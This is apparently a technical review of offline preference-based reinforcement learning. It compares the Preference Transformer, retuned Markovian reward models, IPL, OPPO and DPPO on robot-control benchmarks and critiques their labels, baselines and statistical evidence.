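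$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t w_t^1\,\hat r_t^1\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t w_t^1\,\hat r_t^1\right) + \exp\left(\sum_t w_t^0\,\hat r_t^0\right)}$$

A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, reads the states and actions in order, and its output at each step depends only on the steps so far. A final attention layer then looks in both directions. It compares a vector $q_i$ for each step $i$ with a vector $k_t$ for every step $t$, and turns the results into shares that add up to 1. The weight of step $t$ is the average share it receives over all $H$ steps:

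$$w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{\exp(\langle q_i, k_t\rangle)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\langle q_i, k_{t'}\rangle)}$$

Suppose an ant runs well for 90 steps, with a reward of 1 each, and then lies on its back for 10 steps, with a reward of −1 each. With equal weights its score is 0.8, which is higher than the score of a slower ant that earns 0.5 at every step. If each step on its back gets six times the weight of an ordinary step, its score is (90 − 60)/150, or 0.2, which is lower than the slower ant's 0.5.

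Kim and colleagues use the weights only to fit the labels, then pass $\hat r_t$ alone to IQL, calculated from the 100 most recent steps. The reward therefore depends on history, but the policy receives only the current state. When they also gave the policy and value networks the previous step's predicted reward, the transformer's average score with human labels fell from 49.4 to 37.8 on AntMaze and from 83.7 to 76.9 on Hopper and Walker2d. Kim and colleagues suspect that the cause was IQL's settings, which its developers tuned without such an input.

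They plotted the model's rewards and weights for one successful and one failed clip from a large maze to check what it had learned. The reward rose as the ant neared the goal and fell when the ant flipped over. The weights spiked at the turn towards the goal and at the flip. These clips illustrate the pattern, but two are too few to show how often it holds.

Their strongest evidence that memory helps comes from outside the offline benchmarks. They taught Hopper to do a double backflip using 300 comparisons collected during training. To reward two rotations, a model must track how many the robot has completed. The MR failed to teach the trick from the same number of comparisons. The double backflip has no task reward, so the evidence is video.

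In the benchmark experiments, the same people designed the model, wrote the labelling criteria and gave the labels. They expected labellers to react to context and critical moments, and under their criteria, a fall or a wrong direction overrode distance. Even if the labels are sensible, they may favour a model with event weights more than labels from people outside the project would.

### Where human and scripted labels disagree

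Kim and colleagues print three pairs to show how the human and scripted labels differ, including the flipped ant near the goal. In another AntMaze pair, only the human label takes the ant's direction into account. In the third pair, from walker2d-medium-replay, the scripted label doesn't account for a fall. They favor the human label in all three pairs and print none in which the human made the mistake.

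They also measured label agreement for every task. They chart the rates and describe disagreement as "quite high" throughout, but the text gives no percentages and doesn't explain how they counted neutral answers. Exact ties almost never occur with a scripted teacher on Hopper or Walker2d, so if neutral answers count as disagreements, a labeller who answers neutral on a fifth of the pairs can't agree with the teacher more than 80% of the time.

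The printed pairs suggest that some of the disagreement is systematic, because it follows from criteria the scripted teacher doesn't apply. They are weaker evidence that a reward model needs memory. The ant's recorded state includes its position, orientation and velocity, so even an MR can learn to penalize an ant that is upside down or moving away from the goal.

It is unclear how the scripted teacher ranked AntMaze clips. The AntMaze reward is zero until the ant is within a fixed distance of the goal, so two clips in which the ant never gets that close both have a total reward of zero, and the paper's formula for the teacher can't rank one above the other. Yet Kim and colleagues write that the scripted teacher preferred the ant closer to the goal. That would fit a reward based on distance, but they don't mention one or explain the mismatch.

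The scripted labels seem to have carried information about progress. On antmaze-large-diverse, the transformer scored 44.5 with scripted labels, about the same as IQL with the task reward (44.4). A thousand comparisons that were mostly ties would hardly have led a policy to the test goal from recordings of trips to random places. If the teacher did use distance, though, the AntMaze labels and scores came from different reward functions, which isn't usually the case with scripted labels.

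AntMaze also has a problem with its goals. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) points out that the recordings are based on a new random goal in every episode, but a bug makes the simulator use a single fixed one. The best policy for the recorded task would pass through all the possible goals, while the best policy for the test goes straight to one. When the simulator was changed to pick random goals, current offline algorithms struggled to achieve meaningful scores. Whether the ant is "closer to the goal" therefore depends on which goal the labeller has in mind, and Kim and colleagues' criteria mention only "the goal location".

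### Scores with each source of labels

The table breaks down Kim and colleagues' results by dataset, as normalized scores with standard deviations over eight runs.

| Dataset | MR, scripted | Transformer, scripted | MR, human | Transformer, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| antmaze-medium-play | 64.8 ± 5.2 | 66.1 ± 3.4 | 31.1 ± 17.0 | 70.1 ± 3.8 |
| antmaze-medium-diverse | 4.3 ± 6.3 | 68.1 ± 4.9 | 19.4 ± 9.2 | 65.3 ± 3.6 |
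| antmaze-large-play | 21.0 ± 14.2 | 23.1 ± 13.1 | 24.3 ± 14.0 | 42.4 ± 10.0 |
| antmaze-large-diverse | 15.8 ± 6.3 | 44.5 ± 5.9 | 5.9 ± 6.9 | 19.6 ± 3.7 |
| AntMaze average | 26.3 | 50.0 | 20.2 | 49.4 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 62.8 ± 9.4 | 94.2 ± 6.1 | 11.6 ± 30.3 | 84.5 ± 4.1 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 80.0 ± 33.1 | 39.1 ± 29.3 | 57.8 ± 23.7 | 69.0 ± 33.9 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 65.7 ± 8.2 | 77.1 ± 9.8 | 72.1 ± 2.0 | 71.3 ± 10.3 |
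| walker2d-medium-expert | 110.0 ± 0.5 | 110.0 ± 0.6 | 108.3 ± 3.9 | 110.1 ± 0.2 |
| Locomotion average | 79.6 | 80.1 | 62.4 | 83.7 |

(The scripted AntMaze averages are the published ones. The rows give 26.4 and 50.5, so at least one entry probably contains a misprint.)

On AntMaze, the transformer leads by 23.7 points with scripted labels and 29.2 with human labels. A scripted teacher has no memory and weights every step equally, so the lead with scripted labels can't come from modelling how people watch a clip. Kim and colleagues suggest that the transformer uses history to build a reward that is easier to learn from. Most of its AntMaze lead doesn't depend on human labels, and someone who had tested only with the scripted teacher would have chosen the same model.

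The results differ on the two Hopper and two Walker2d datasets, which Kim and colleagues group as locomotion. With scripted labels, the transformer's average lead is only half a point, with a 31-point win on hopper-medium-replay and a 41-point loss on hopper-medium-expert. With human labels, it wins by 73 points on hopper-medium-replay and by 11 on hopper-medium-expert, and its average lead grows by 21 points. The reversal on hopper-medium-expert accounts for 13 of those 21 points, more than the MR's collapse on hopper-medium-replay does.

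The standard deviations give a rough idea of how far to trust these gaps. The standard error of a difference between two eight-run averages is the square root of the summed squared deviations divided by eight. For hopper-medium-expert with human labels, that is

$$\sqrt{\frac{23.7^2 + 33.9^2}{8}} \approx 14.6$$

The gap of 11.2 is smaller than its standard error, so the human-label results don't show which model is better on this dataset. The MR's 40.9-point lead with scripted labels is 2.6 standard errors, which is only suggestive for one of many comparisons. Scores for IQL with the task reward vary just as much on this dataset, with a mean of 73.6 and a standard deviation of 41.5. Kim and colleagues added to the noise by testing each Hopper and Walker2d policy on only ten episodes, compared with 100 for AntMaze.

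Over all four locomotion datasets, the transformer's lead grows by 20.8 points, with a standard error of about 6, so random variation between runs alone is unlikely to explain the growth. It could explain the growth on AntMaze, which is 5.5 points with a standard error of about 3. On Walker2d, the transformer has no clear advantage with human labels. On the robot-arm tasks, the two models' average success rates are within two percentage points of each other with either source of labels.

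Kim and colleagues conclude from the baselines' drop on locomotion that tests with scripted teachers can mislead, and they call for a new benchmark. But the drop may not be due to the labels being human. One possible cause is how they rescaled the learned rewards. The formula in their appendix subtracts the best trajectory's total from the reward of a single step. If that total is positive, nearly every reward becomes strongly negative, which in Hopper would favor falling early. The formula is probably a misprint, since the transformer scored 84.5, but the results are still sensitive to the reward's overall level. Another possible cause is how the MR baseline was tuned, which later researchers examined with the same labels.

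### The authors as judges of the trained policies

Scores based on the task reward can't show whether a policy does what the labellers wanted, so Kim and colleagues also had evaluators compare policies directly on the four AntMaze tasks. For each comparison, an evaluator saw one run by a policy trained with the transformer's reward and one by a policy trained with a baseline's reward, without knowing which was which, and chose the better run. On average across 40 sets of comparisons, evaluators preferred the transformer's policies to both the MR's and the recurrent network's.

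The authors were again the evaluators. Hiding the source of each run protects against favouritism, and asking the original labellers is a reasonable way to find out whether a policy learned what they meant, but their judgements can't show that anyone else would want the same behaviour. They also skipped pairs in which both policies failed equally, so the results measure how often one policy was preferred, not how often either was good.

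### What eight seeds leave out

The eight runs behind each score differ in their random seed, which determines the networks' starting weights and other random choices in training. Kim and colleagues retrained both the reward model and the policy each time, but always on the dataset's only set of human labels. The standard deviation therefore doesn't measure how much the score would change if they had labelled the clips again or labelled different ones.

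If $\sigma_\text{seed}$ is the variation between seeds and $\sigma_\text{label}$ the variation between sets of labels, the average of eight runs on one set has a variance of

$$\sigma_\text{label}^2 + \frac{\sigma_\text{seed}^2}{8}$$

More seeds shrink only the second term. The published standard deviation estimates $\sigma_\text{seed}$ and contains no information about $\sigma_\text{label}$.

With 100 comparisons, the missing term could be large. Suppose that in 5% of all pairs from hopper-medium-expert, the outcome depends on an unsteady landing. A random set of 100 would contain five such pairs on average, but any number from one to nine would be unsurprising. A reward model trained on nine of them may learn to penalize bad landings, and one trained on a single pair probably won't. All eight seeds would use the same set, so they would all have the same number of these pairs.

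Replacing scripted labels with human labels raised the transformer's score from 23.1 to 42.4 on antmaze-large-play but lowered it from 44.5 to 19.6 on antmaze-large-diverse. The two tasks use the same maze and labelling criteria and differ only in the recorded trips. Both changes are more than three standard errors, so another eight seeds would probably give a similar result, but a second round of labelling might not.

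A comparison between two models on the same labels is safer, because some of the luck affects both equally. But a set of labels with many conspicuous falls may help a model with event weights more than it helps the MR. Researchers could estimate part of the variation with little extra work by retraining on random subsets of the existing labels. Someone would have to label the same pairs again to find out how consistent the answers are.

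### The dataset in 2026

Researchers still use the dataset, though not always for its human judgements. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from June 2026, uses Kim and colleagues' pairs of clips for four Hopper and Walker2d datasets in its main experiments, but replaces their human labels with scripted ones on three of the four, citing common practice. Each method gets ten labelled pairs, and the paper's method, VOTP, uses a video model to guess labels for more pairs.

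The exception is hopper-medium-replay, which keeps the human labels because scripted ones "remain ineffective across baselines", even in large numbers. On the same dataset, Kim and colleagues found that all three of their reward models did better with scripted labels than with human ones, and their transformer reached 94.2. The 2026 paper's own "Oracle" baseline, described as a standard reward model with scripted labels for the additional pairs, scored 91.3 there, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that scripted labels are ineffective. Differences in implementation seem a likelier explanation for these conflicts than the labels themselves.

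This choice of label source also affects the main result. VOTP averages 92.8 on the four datasets, against 65.3 for the standard reward model trained on ten labels. Three of those datasets have scripted labels and one has human labels. Half of the 27-point lead comes from hopper-medium-replay.

*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) uses the Preference Transformer model but not its labels. Yang and colleagues propose a way to choose the most informative comparisons, and test it on AntMaze and on Meta-World robot-arm tasks with ten comparisons per task. Their clips are 50 steps long and their algorithm selects its own pairs, so Kim and colleagues' labels wouldn't match its comparisons. They define a preference label as one given by human labellers, but when describing the experiments they don't say who, or what program, answered the questions.

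The Preference Transformer is one of their baselines, and with so few labels it can do worse than training with no reward information. On the Meta-World push task it scored 16.7, while training with zero reward scored 57.5. On the sweep task the scores were 8.0 and 29.0.

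## The same human labels with a better-tuned reward model

The Markovian reward model (MR) scored only 11.6 on hopper-medium-replay with the labels that Kim and colleagues made. Either the labels or the training could explain the low score. In *Inverse Preference Learning*, Hejna and Sadigh (2023) trained an MR again on the same labels, as a fair baseline for their method of the same name (IPL), which has no reward network. Their MR scored 70.2 on hopper-medium-replay and 103.0 on hopper-medium-expert, where the original had scored 57.8.

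### How IPL gets a reward from a value function

The two-stage method fits a reward and then works out the value $Q$ that follows from it. IPL does this in reverse. For a fixed policy, $Q$ satisfies the Bellman equation, which says that the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

Solving for the reward gives what Hejna and Sadigh call the inverse Bellman operator:

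$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

For a fixed policy, reward functions and $Q$-functions correspond one to one. A network that has learned $Q$ therefore already determines a reward, and a separate reward network would be redundant. For example, if an action has a $Q$ of 50 and leads to a state with a $V$ of 50, then with a discount of 0.99 its implied reward is 50 − 0.99 × 50, or 0.5.

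Hejna and Sadigh put this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of $\hat r$ and keep the same cross-entropy loss, but training now adjusts $Q$. If the labeller prefers $\sigma^1$, training raises the value of the actions recorded in $\sigma^1$ relative to the value of the states they lead to. The implied reward depends only on the current state and action, so IPL, like an MR, cannot take earlier steps into account.

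### Why the implied reward needs a penalty

The labels don't determine the reward's overall level, and IPL has no rescaling step to set it. The level matters because adding $c$ to every reward adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to every $Q$. In the example above, raising both values from 50 to 150 raises the implied reward by 1, to 150 − 148.5 = 1.5. If the reward rises by 1 at every step, both versions fit the labels equally well. The loss therefore has no single best $Q$, and the values can keep growing during training.

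To prevent this, Hejna and Sadigh add a penalty on large implied rewards, with a strength $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}(Q) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(Q) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[r_Q(s,a)^2\right]$$

The penalty is averaged over both the labelled segments and the rest of the dataset. Among rewards that differ only by a constant, the penalty is smallest for the one that averages zero, so it determines that constant. It also discourages rewards that change sharply between nearly identical actions. When Hejna and Sadigh removed the penalty, IPL's score on walker2d-medium-replay fell from 59.9 to 4.9, and its average over eight tasks fell from 79.2 to 38.0.

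### The alternating updates

Fitting $Q$ once isn't enough, because the implied reward also depends on $V$, which reflects how the agent will act later. A $Q$ that explains the labels for an agent that goes on to act badly won't produce a good policy. IPL therefore repeats three updates, the last two of which come from IQL:

1. Draw 8 labelled pairs and 256 unlabelled steps, and adjust $Q$ to reduce the loss above.
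2. Adjust $V$ with IQL's lopsided squared error.
3. Adjust the policy with IQL's weighted imitation of the recorded actions.

When $V$ rises in some state, the implied reward of the action that led there falls. If the labels still favour that action, the next round raises its $Q$ to compensate. In this way, value passes back from later steps to earlier ones, as in ordinary Q-learning.

Hejna and Sadigh prove that, for problems whose states and actions can all be listed in a table, IPL converges to the best policy for the reward that fits the labels under the same penalty. A two-stage method with that penalty would have the same target policy. The theory therefore supports IPL as a simpler method but is no reason to expect higher scores from it.

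### What changed in the baseline

Hejna and Sadigh kept the reward network at two layers of 256 units and used the same IQL settings as Kim and colleagues. They attribute the higher scores to careful tuning of the reward model and to data augmentation.

The augmentation cuts a random 64-step window out of each 100-step segment and keeps the original label, so each labelled pair provides 37 training examples. Some of these are misleading. If the labeller rejected a clip because the robot fell at step 90, about 70% of the windows omit the fall but are still labelled as worse. Even so, Hejna and Sadigh's learning curves show a large benefit for the MR on Hopper. The method suits models that score each step separately, and Hejna and Sadigh consider it inapplicable to models that use history, such as the Preference Transformer.

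They trained the reward network for 20,000 steps. In their tests, the MR's score varied greatly with this number, and the network easily underfitted the labels on walker2d-medium-replay and overfitted them on walker2d-medium-expert. Choosing the number properly usually means holding back some labels for validation, which is a significant loss of training data when there are only 100. The tests also measured success by running policies in the simulator, so they show that good settings exist, but someone with only the labels might not have found them.

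### Results on eight tasks

The table gives normalized scores for Hopper and Walker2d and success rates in percent for the robot arm. The "skilled" arm data came from one operator and the "mixed" data from six. The columns for the first MR and the Preference Transformer repeat the results of Kim and colleagues.

| Task | MR, first published | Preference Transformer | MR, retuned | IPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
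| hopper-medium-replay | 11.6 | 84.5 | 70.2 ± 35.0 | 73.6 ± 6.7 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 57.8 | 69.0 | 103.0 ± 5.6 | 74.5 ± 10.1 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 72.1 | 71.3 | 68.8 ± 5.6 | 59.9 ± 5.1 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 108.3 | 110.1 | 109.1 ± 1.3 | 108.5 ± 0.6 |
| Lift a cube, skilled | 84.8 | 91.8 | 98.8 ± 2.3 | 97.6 ± 2.9 |
| Lift a cube, mixed | 91.0 | 86.8 | 90.0 ± 4.5 | 87.2 ± 5.3 |
| Move a can, skilled | 68.0 | 69.7 | 76.4 ± 3.7 | 74.8 ± 2.4 |
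| Move a can, mixed | 47.5 | 50.5 | 53.6 ± 7.9 | 57.6 ± 5.0 |
| Mean | 67.6 | 79.2 | 83.7 | 79.2 |

The retuned MR has the highest mean, slightly above the 81.5 that IQL reached with the task reward. Its 16-point gain over the first MR is almost six standard errors, so random variation between runs can't plausibly explain it. Four-fifths of the gain comes from the two Hopper datasets.

Results for B-REX, an older method tested in the same experiments, also suggest that the first MR was poorly trained. B-REX's learned reward was just a weighted sum of random combinations of the state and action values. It still scored 62.0 on hopper-medium-replay and 85.1 on hopper-medium-expert, well above the first MR on both, but only 10.3 on walker2d-medium-replay.

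In the original comparison, the first MR scored 17 points lower with human labels than with scripted ones over the four Hopper and Walker2d datasets. The retuned MR averaged 87.8 with the human labels, higher than the first MR with either kind, so the human labels did contain enough information for a model without memory. Hejna and Sadigh didn't run the retuned MR with scripted labels on these tasks, so it is unknown whether it would have done even better with them.

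The results don't show that the MR is better than the Preference Transformer. The MR's lead of 4.5 points is only 1.7 standard errors, and Hejna and Sadigh ran five seeds, while the original experiments used eight. They also took the transformer's scores from the original paper, so they compared a model they had tuned with one they hadn't.

### "Same or better" on six of eight tasks

Hejna and Sadigh write that IPL matches or beats their MR on six of the eight tasks. Its mean score is higher on only two, hopper-medium-replay and the mixed can task. They seem to have counted small gaps as ties, since their results table highlights every score within 95% of the best one, and four of IPL's six lower scores meet that standard.

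The MR benefits more from the same margin. Its 70.2 on hopper-medium-replay is 95.4% of IPL's score, which also counts as a tie, so the MR ties or beats IPL on seven tasks. IPL trails by 28.5 and 8.9 points on the two tasks where it falls outside the margin. The hopper-medium-expert gap alone accounts for almost 80% of the difference between their means.

### The case for IPL

IPL's main advantage is simplicity. It has about 279,000 parameters, compared with 348,000 for the MR and 2.9 million for the Preference Transformer. It also matches the transformer's mean without using history.

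Researchers using IPL don't have to choose a reward network's size, learning rate, batch size or stopping point. They have to choose $\lambda$ instead. Hejna and Sadigh found that it usually made little difference unless they changed it a lot, though they used 0.5 for the running robots and 4 for the arm. Given how badly the first MR did, having fewer settings to get wrong is a benefit.

IPL's scores also varied less between seeds, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 compared with 8.2 for the retuned MR. Hejna and Sadigh attribute this to errors in a separate reward model carrying over into $Q$ and getting worse there. But the whole difference comes from hopper-medium-replay, without which the averages are 4.5 for IPL and 4.4 for the MR. On that dataset the MR has a standard deviation of 35 around a mean of 70.2, which is roughly what four runs near 88 and one near zero would produce,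 so a single failed run could be responsible.

The tie with the Preference Transformer depends on augmentation. Without it, IPL's mean drops to 74.2. Hejna and Sadigh describe the benefit as minor for the running robots. That is true of three datasets, but on hopper-medium-expert, removing augmentation lowered the score from 74.5 to 51.3, the largest change on any task.

IPL can also be unstable, because the implied reward keeps changing while the policy learns from it. Its scores often peaked before the end of training, but Hejna and Sadigh report the final scores, which is the stricter choice. They note that stopping early would have put IPL ahead of the transformer on hopper-medium-replay, but choosing when to stop would require a simulator or some other way to evaluate the policy.

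### Later runs on the same labels

Other researchers have since retrained these models on Kim and colleagues' labels. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, reimplemented the MR, the Preference Transformer and IPL. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PrefMMT*, ran the MR and the Preference Transformer with only 100 labelled pairs per task, a fifth of the number available for the medium-replay datasets. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* includes a new run of the transformer but no MR. The means in the table cover the two Hopper and two Walker2d datasets.

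| Experiment | MR, hopper-medium-replay | MR, hopper-medium-expert | MR, mean | Preference Transformer, mean | IQL with task reward, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 11.6 ± 30.3 | 57.8 ± 23.7 | 62.4 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Hejna and Sadigh | 70.2 ± 35.0 | 103.0 ± 5.6 | 87.8 | not re-run | not re-run |
| Gao and colleagues | 64.3 ± 18.2 | 86.3 ± 21.6 | 77.7 | 80.6 | 99.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 29.7 ± 4.0 | 76.9 ± 1.0 | 69.5 | 83.0 | 76.0 |
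| *Similarity as Reward Alignment* | not run | not run | not run | 87.1 | 89.5 |

Gao and colleagues provide the fairest comparison because they implemented both models themselves and gave each the full set of labels. In their results, the transformer led by 2.9 points, with a standard error of about 5, whereas Kim and colleagues had found a lead of 21 points.

Gao and colleagues also identify negative rewards as a specific cause of failure. For Hopper and Walker2d, they made the reward network's last layer replace negative outputs with zero. Without such a restriction, performance "severely deteriorates" on some of the tasks. They suspect this is due to the survival instinct that Li and colleagues described, since negative rewards give the agent a reason to end the episode by falling. This suggests that the first MR may have failed because of the overall level of its rewards and not because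 it lacked memory. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out negative rewards builds in an assumption that may not hold for the true reward, so they print the originally published scores next to their own.

IPL's mean on the four datasets fell from 79.1 to 68.1 when Gao and colleagues ran it, even though they kept its original settings. Its scores varied slightly more between seeds than the MR's. IPL has no reward network to restrict, and its penalty pulls the implied rewards towards an average of zero, which leaves some of them negative. That may partly explain the drop, but they didn't test it.

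How the MR compares with other methods also depends on the offline algorithm. When Gao and colleagues replaced IQL with AWAC, an algorithm that uses the policy's own actions to update its value estimates, the transformer averaged 79.1, the MR 64.2 and IPL 45.1. The transformer then led the MR by about 15 points, with the same labels and the same kinds of reward model.

The last column of the table involves no labels, yet its means range from 76.0 to 99.7. On hopper-medium-expert, IQL with the task reward scored 69.2 in one paper and 107.4 in another. Differences in implementation and random variation can therefore move a score by more than the 21-point lead that Kim and colleagues reported for their transformer. Comparing scores from different papers is weak evidence about the reward models or the labels.

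### AntMaze and the weak baseline since then

Hejna and Sadigh didn't test AntMaze, where the Preference Transformer's original lead over the MR was largest, at 29 points with human labels. Zhao and colleagues found a 24-point lead there (41.1 against 17.3). Better tuning or augmentation might close that gap as it did on Hopper, but neither experiment tests this. Some later papers avoid AntMaze because of the bug that gives the simulator a single fixed goal. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* leaves it out of its main results, and *Similarity as Reward Alignment* doesn't use it at all.

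Very low MR scores still appear in new papers. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report 27.5 for the MR on hopper-medium-replay, compared with 85.8 for their own model, which combines four reward models to handle annotators who disagree. They used crowdsourced labels, but noisier labelling may not explain the lower score. In *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a plain reward network with IQL scored 91.7 on the same dataset, also with crowdsourced labels. With Conservative Q-Learning in place of IQL, it scored 2.3.

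## Other methods without a reward model and the labels behind their gains

IPL roughly matched the Preference Transformer on Kim and colleagues' labels, but it didn't beat a well-tuned Markovian reward model (MR). Researchers have reported larger gains for other methods that don't use a reward model. Some of these gains come from human labels and others from labels computed by a program. The baselines range from scores copied from an earlier paper to models the researchers trained themselves.

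### OPPO and a vector for the ideal behaviour

Kang and colleagues argue that a reward model loses information because it reduces a labeller's wishes to one number per step. Their method, offline preference-guided policy optimization (OPPO), describes a stretch of behaviour with a vector $z$ of 16 numbers (8 for HalfCheetah). Training alternates between two steps:

1. An encoder turns a recording into a vector, and a policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ learns to reproduce the recording from that vector. This step needs no labels.
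2. A separate vector $z^*$ stands for the ideal behaviour. Training moves it towards the vectors of preferred segments and away from those of rejected ones, and adjusts the encoder to make this easier.

The second step minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(\lVert z^*-z^+\rVert - \lVert z^*-z^-\rVert + m,\; 0\right)\right]$$

where $z^+$ belongs to the preferred segment, $z^-$ to the rejected one, and the margin $m$ is 1. If $z^*$ is 3 units from the preferred segment and 3.5 from the rejected one, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero once the rejected segment is at least one unit further away. The finished policy always receives $z^*$ as its input.

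Kang and colleagues' main results use 50,000 scripted labels per dataset. OPPO scored a total of 717.7 across nine Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah datasets. The closest comparison is with a Decision Transformer, a policy that picks actions to match a target total reward. Trained on a learned reward, it totalled 683.0, so OPPO led by an average of 3.9 points per dataset. OPPO's total was 41.8 points higher on the three Hopper datasets but 9.5 lower on Walker2d. With three seeds per method, hopper-medium is the only Hopper dataset where OPPO's lead exceeds two standard errors.

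This baseline may also have been at a disadvantage. At test time, Kang and colleagues gave it the target return used in the original Decision Transformer paper, and that target is on the task reward's scale. A learned reward has no fixed scale, so the target may have been far too high or too low.

They then tested OPPO on the labels that Kim and colleagues made themselves. It averaged 95.6 on the four Hopper and Walker2d datasets, compared with 83.7 for the Preference Transformer. On the robot arm, OPPO averaged 88.9 and the transformer 74.7. The transformer's scores match Kim and colleagues' published scores, so they are copies, not new runs. Most of the gain in each group comes from one dataset. OPPO leads by 38.8 points on hopper-medium-expert and by 36.2 on moving a can with mixed-skill data.

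The gain may have little to do with how OPPO handles preferences. Its policy is a transformer that reads up to 20 recent steps, while IQL's policy receives only the current state. Reading more steps could help with recordings from six operators who work in different ways, regardless of the labels. The Decision Transformer would be a better control because its policy is also a transformer. OPPO's lead over it was small with scripted labels, and Kang and colleagues didn't run the Decision Transformer with human labels.

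On hopper-medium-replay, OPPO also scored higher with 500 human labels (93.1, standard deviation 1.3) than with 500 scripted ones (68.5, standard deviation 22.8). The difference is a little under two standard errors, and the two sets of labels cover different pairs, so this is only weak evidence that the human labels were more useful.

### DPPO and distance from the preferred segment

Gaon An, Junhyeok Lee and colleagues take a more direct route in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. Their method, DPPO, measures how far a policy is from a recorded segment of $H$ steps by comparing the actions it would take with the recorded ones:

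$$d(\pi,\sigma) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)}\lVert \tilde a - a_t\rVert$$

Training then maximizes a score that is high when the policy is closer to the preferred segment $\sigma^+$ than to the rejected segment $\sigma^-$:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\exp(-d(\pi,\sigma^+))}{\exp(-d(\pi,\sigma^+)) + \exp(-\lambda\, d(\pi,\sigma^-))}\right]$$

With $\lambda = 1$, only the difference between the distances matters. A policy at distances of 0.2 and 0.6 would score the same as one at 1.2 and 1.6, although the second policy imitates neither segment. Setting $\lambda$ below 1 gives the first policy the higher score.

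A few hundred labelled pairs are too few to train a policy this way, so DPPO first trains a transformer to predict the labels. The transformer then labels pairs drawn from the whole dataset. DPPO therefore learns a model of the labeller instead of a reward model. DPPO rounds each prediction to a definite choice, so a pair predicted with 51% confidence counts as much as one predicted with 99%. A penalty keeps the prediction near 50% when two segments overlap heavily, because a person could hardly tell them apart.

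An and colleagues reused Kim and colleagues' labels for Hopper, Walker2d and the Adroit pen task, but used only 100 of the 500 available pairs for walker2d-medium-replay. They made their own labels for HalfCheetah and Kitchen, with 500 pairs for halfcheetah-medium-replay and 100 for each of the other three datasets.

These new author labels stay close to the task reward. For HalfCheetah, the labellers judged by distance first and used stable posture only to break near-ties, whereas Kim and colleagues used the reverse order for Hopper and Walker2d. For Kitchen, the labellers preferred the arm that had completed more of the required subtasks. Success on these datasets is evidence that DPPO can learn from people who apply the benchmark's objective by hand, but it doesn't show how DPPO handles labellers who want something else.

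The main baseline is the Preference Transformer, retrained with the official code and default settings. There is no MR, tuned or otherwise.

| Tasks | Who made the labels | DPPO | Preference Transformer with IQL | IQL with task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah (six datasets) | Kim and colleagues; An and colleagues for HalfCheetah | 78.8 | 67.8 | 82.7 |
| Adroit pen (two datasets) | Kim and colleagues | 75.7 | 48.0 | 52.6 |
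| Kitchen (two datasets) | An and colleagues | 51.0 | 44.1 | 54.7 |

The retrained transformer averaged 70.2 on the four Hopper and Walker2d datasets, compared with the published 83.7. DPPO averaged 85.0 on the same datasets, so it leads the retrained transformer by 14.8 points but the published result by only 1.3. Part of the transformer's drop probably comes from using fewer labels for walker2d-medium-replay, where its score fell from 71.3 to 43.3.

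On Kitchen, some of DPPO's gain comes from the overlap penalty, which can also be added to a reward model. With it, the transformer's average rose from 44.1 to 49.4, within two points of DPPO. (The two Kitchen scores behind that average are identical, standard deviations included, so one of them may be a misprint.)

The pen result is the most striking because DPPO beat IQL even when IQL had the task reward. An and colleagues suggest that value-based methods struggle with the hand's 24-dimensional actions. If so, the gain comes from avoiding value estimates and is weak evidence that the preferences helped. Imitating all the recordings without any labels would test this, but the only imitation result they report for pen uses the top 10% of recordings, ranked by the learned reward. For pen-human, that is two or three of the 25 demonstrations.

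An and colleagues also repeated their experiments with a scripted teacher. DPPO still had the best average, and both it and the transformer with IQL scored similarly to how they had with human labels. The transformer with Conservative Q-Learning did much worse than it had with human labels, so a comparison based only on scripted labels would have exaggerated how badly it does.

### Regret instead of summed reward

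OPPO and DPPO compare behaviour without a formula for how a person values it. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) uses one, but replaces the Bradley–Terry model's summed reward with regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour.

The idea comes from Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that the best policy could still collect from state $s$. If the environment has no randomness, the regret of a segment that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_H$ is

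$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \left(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_H)\right)$$

The segment with the lower regret is more likely to win:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(\text{regret}(\sigma^0) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1))\right)}$$

In the Walker2d pair from the first section, the sprint that ends in a fall has a total reward of 3 and the steady walk has 2. Suppose the best policy could collect 100 from the start of either clip, 98 from the end of the steady walk, and 5 from the end of the sprint. The steady walk then has a regret of 100 − (2 + 98) = 0, and the sprint has a regret of 100 − (3 + 5) = 92. A teacher that uses regret therefore prefers the steady walk, as the person did, even though the task reward is unchanged.

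Regret can also distinguish segments that have the same summed reward. Knox and colleagues give the example of a task with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal. If one two-step segment heads straight for the goal and another heads away from it, both total −2, but only the one heading away has regret.

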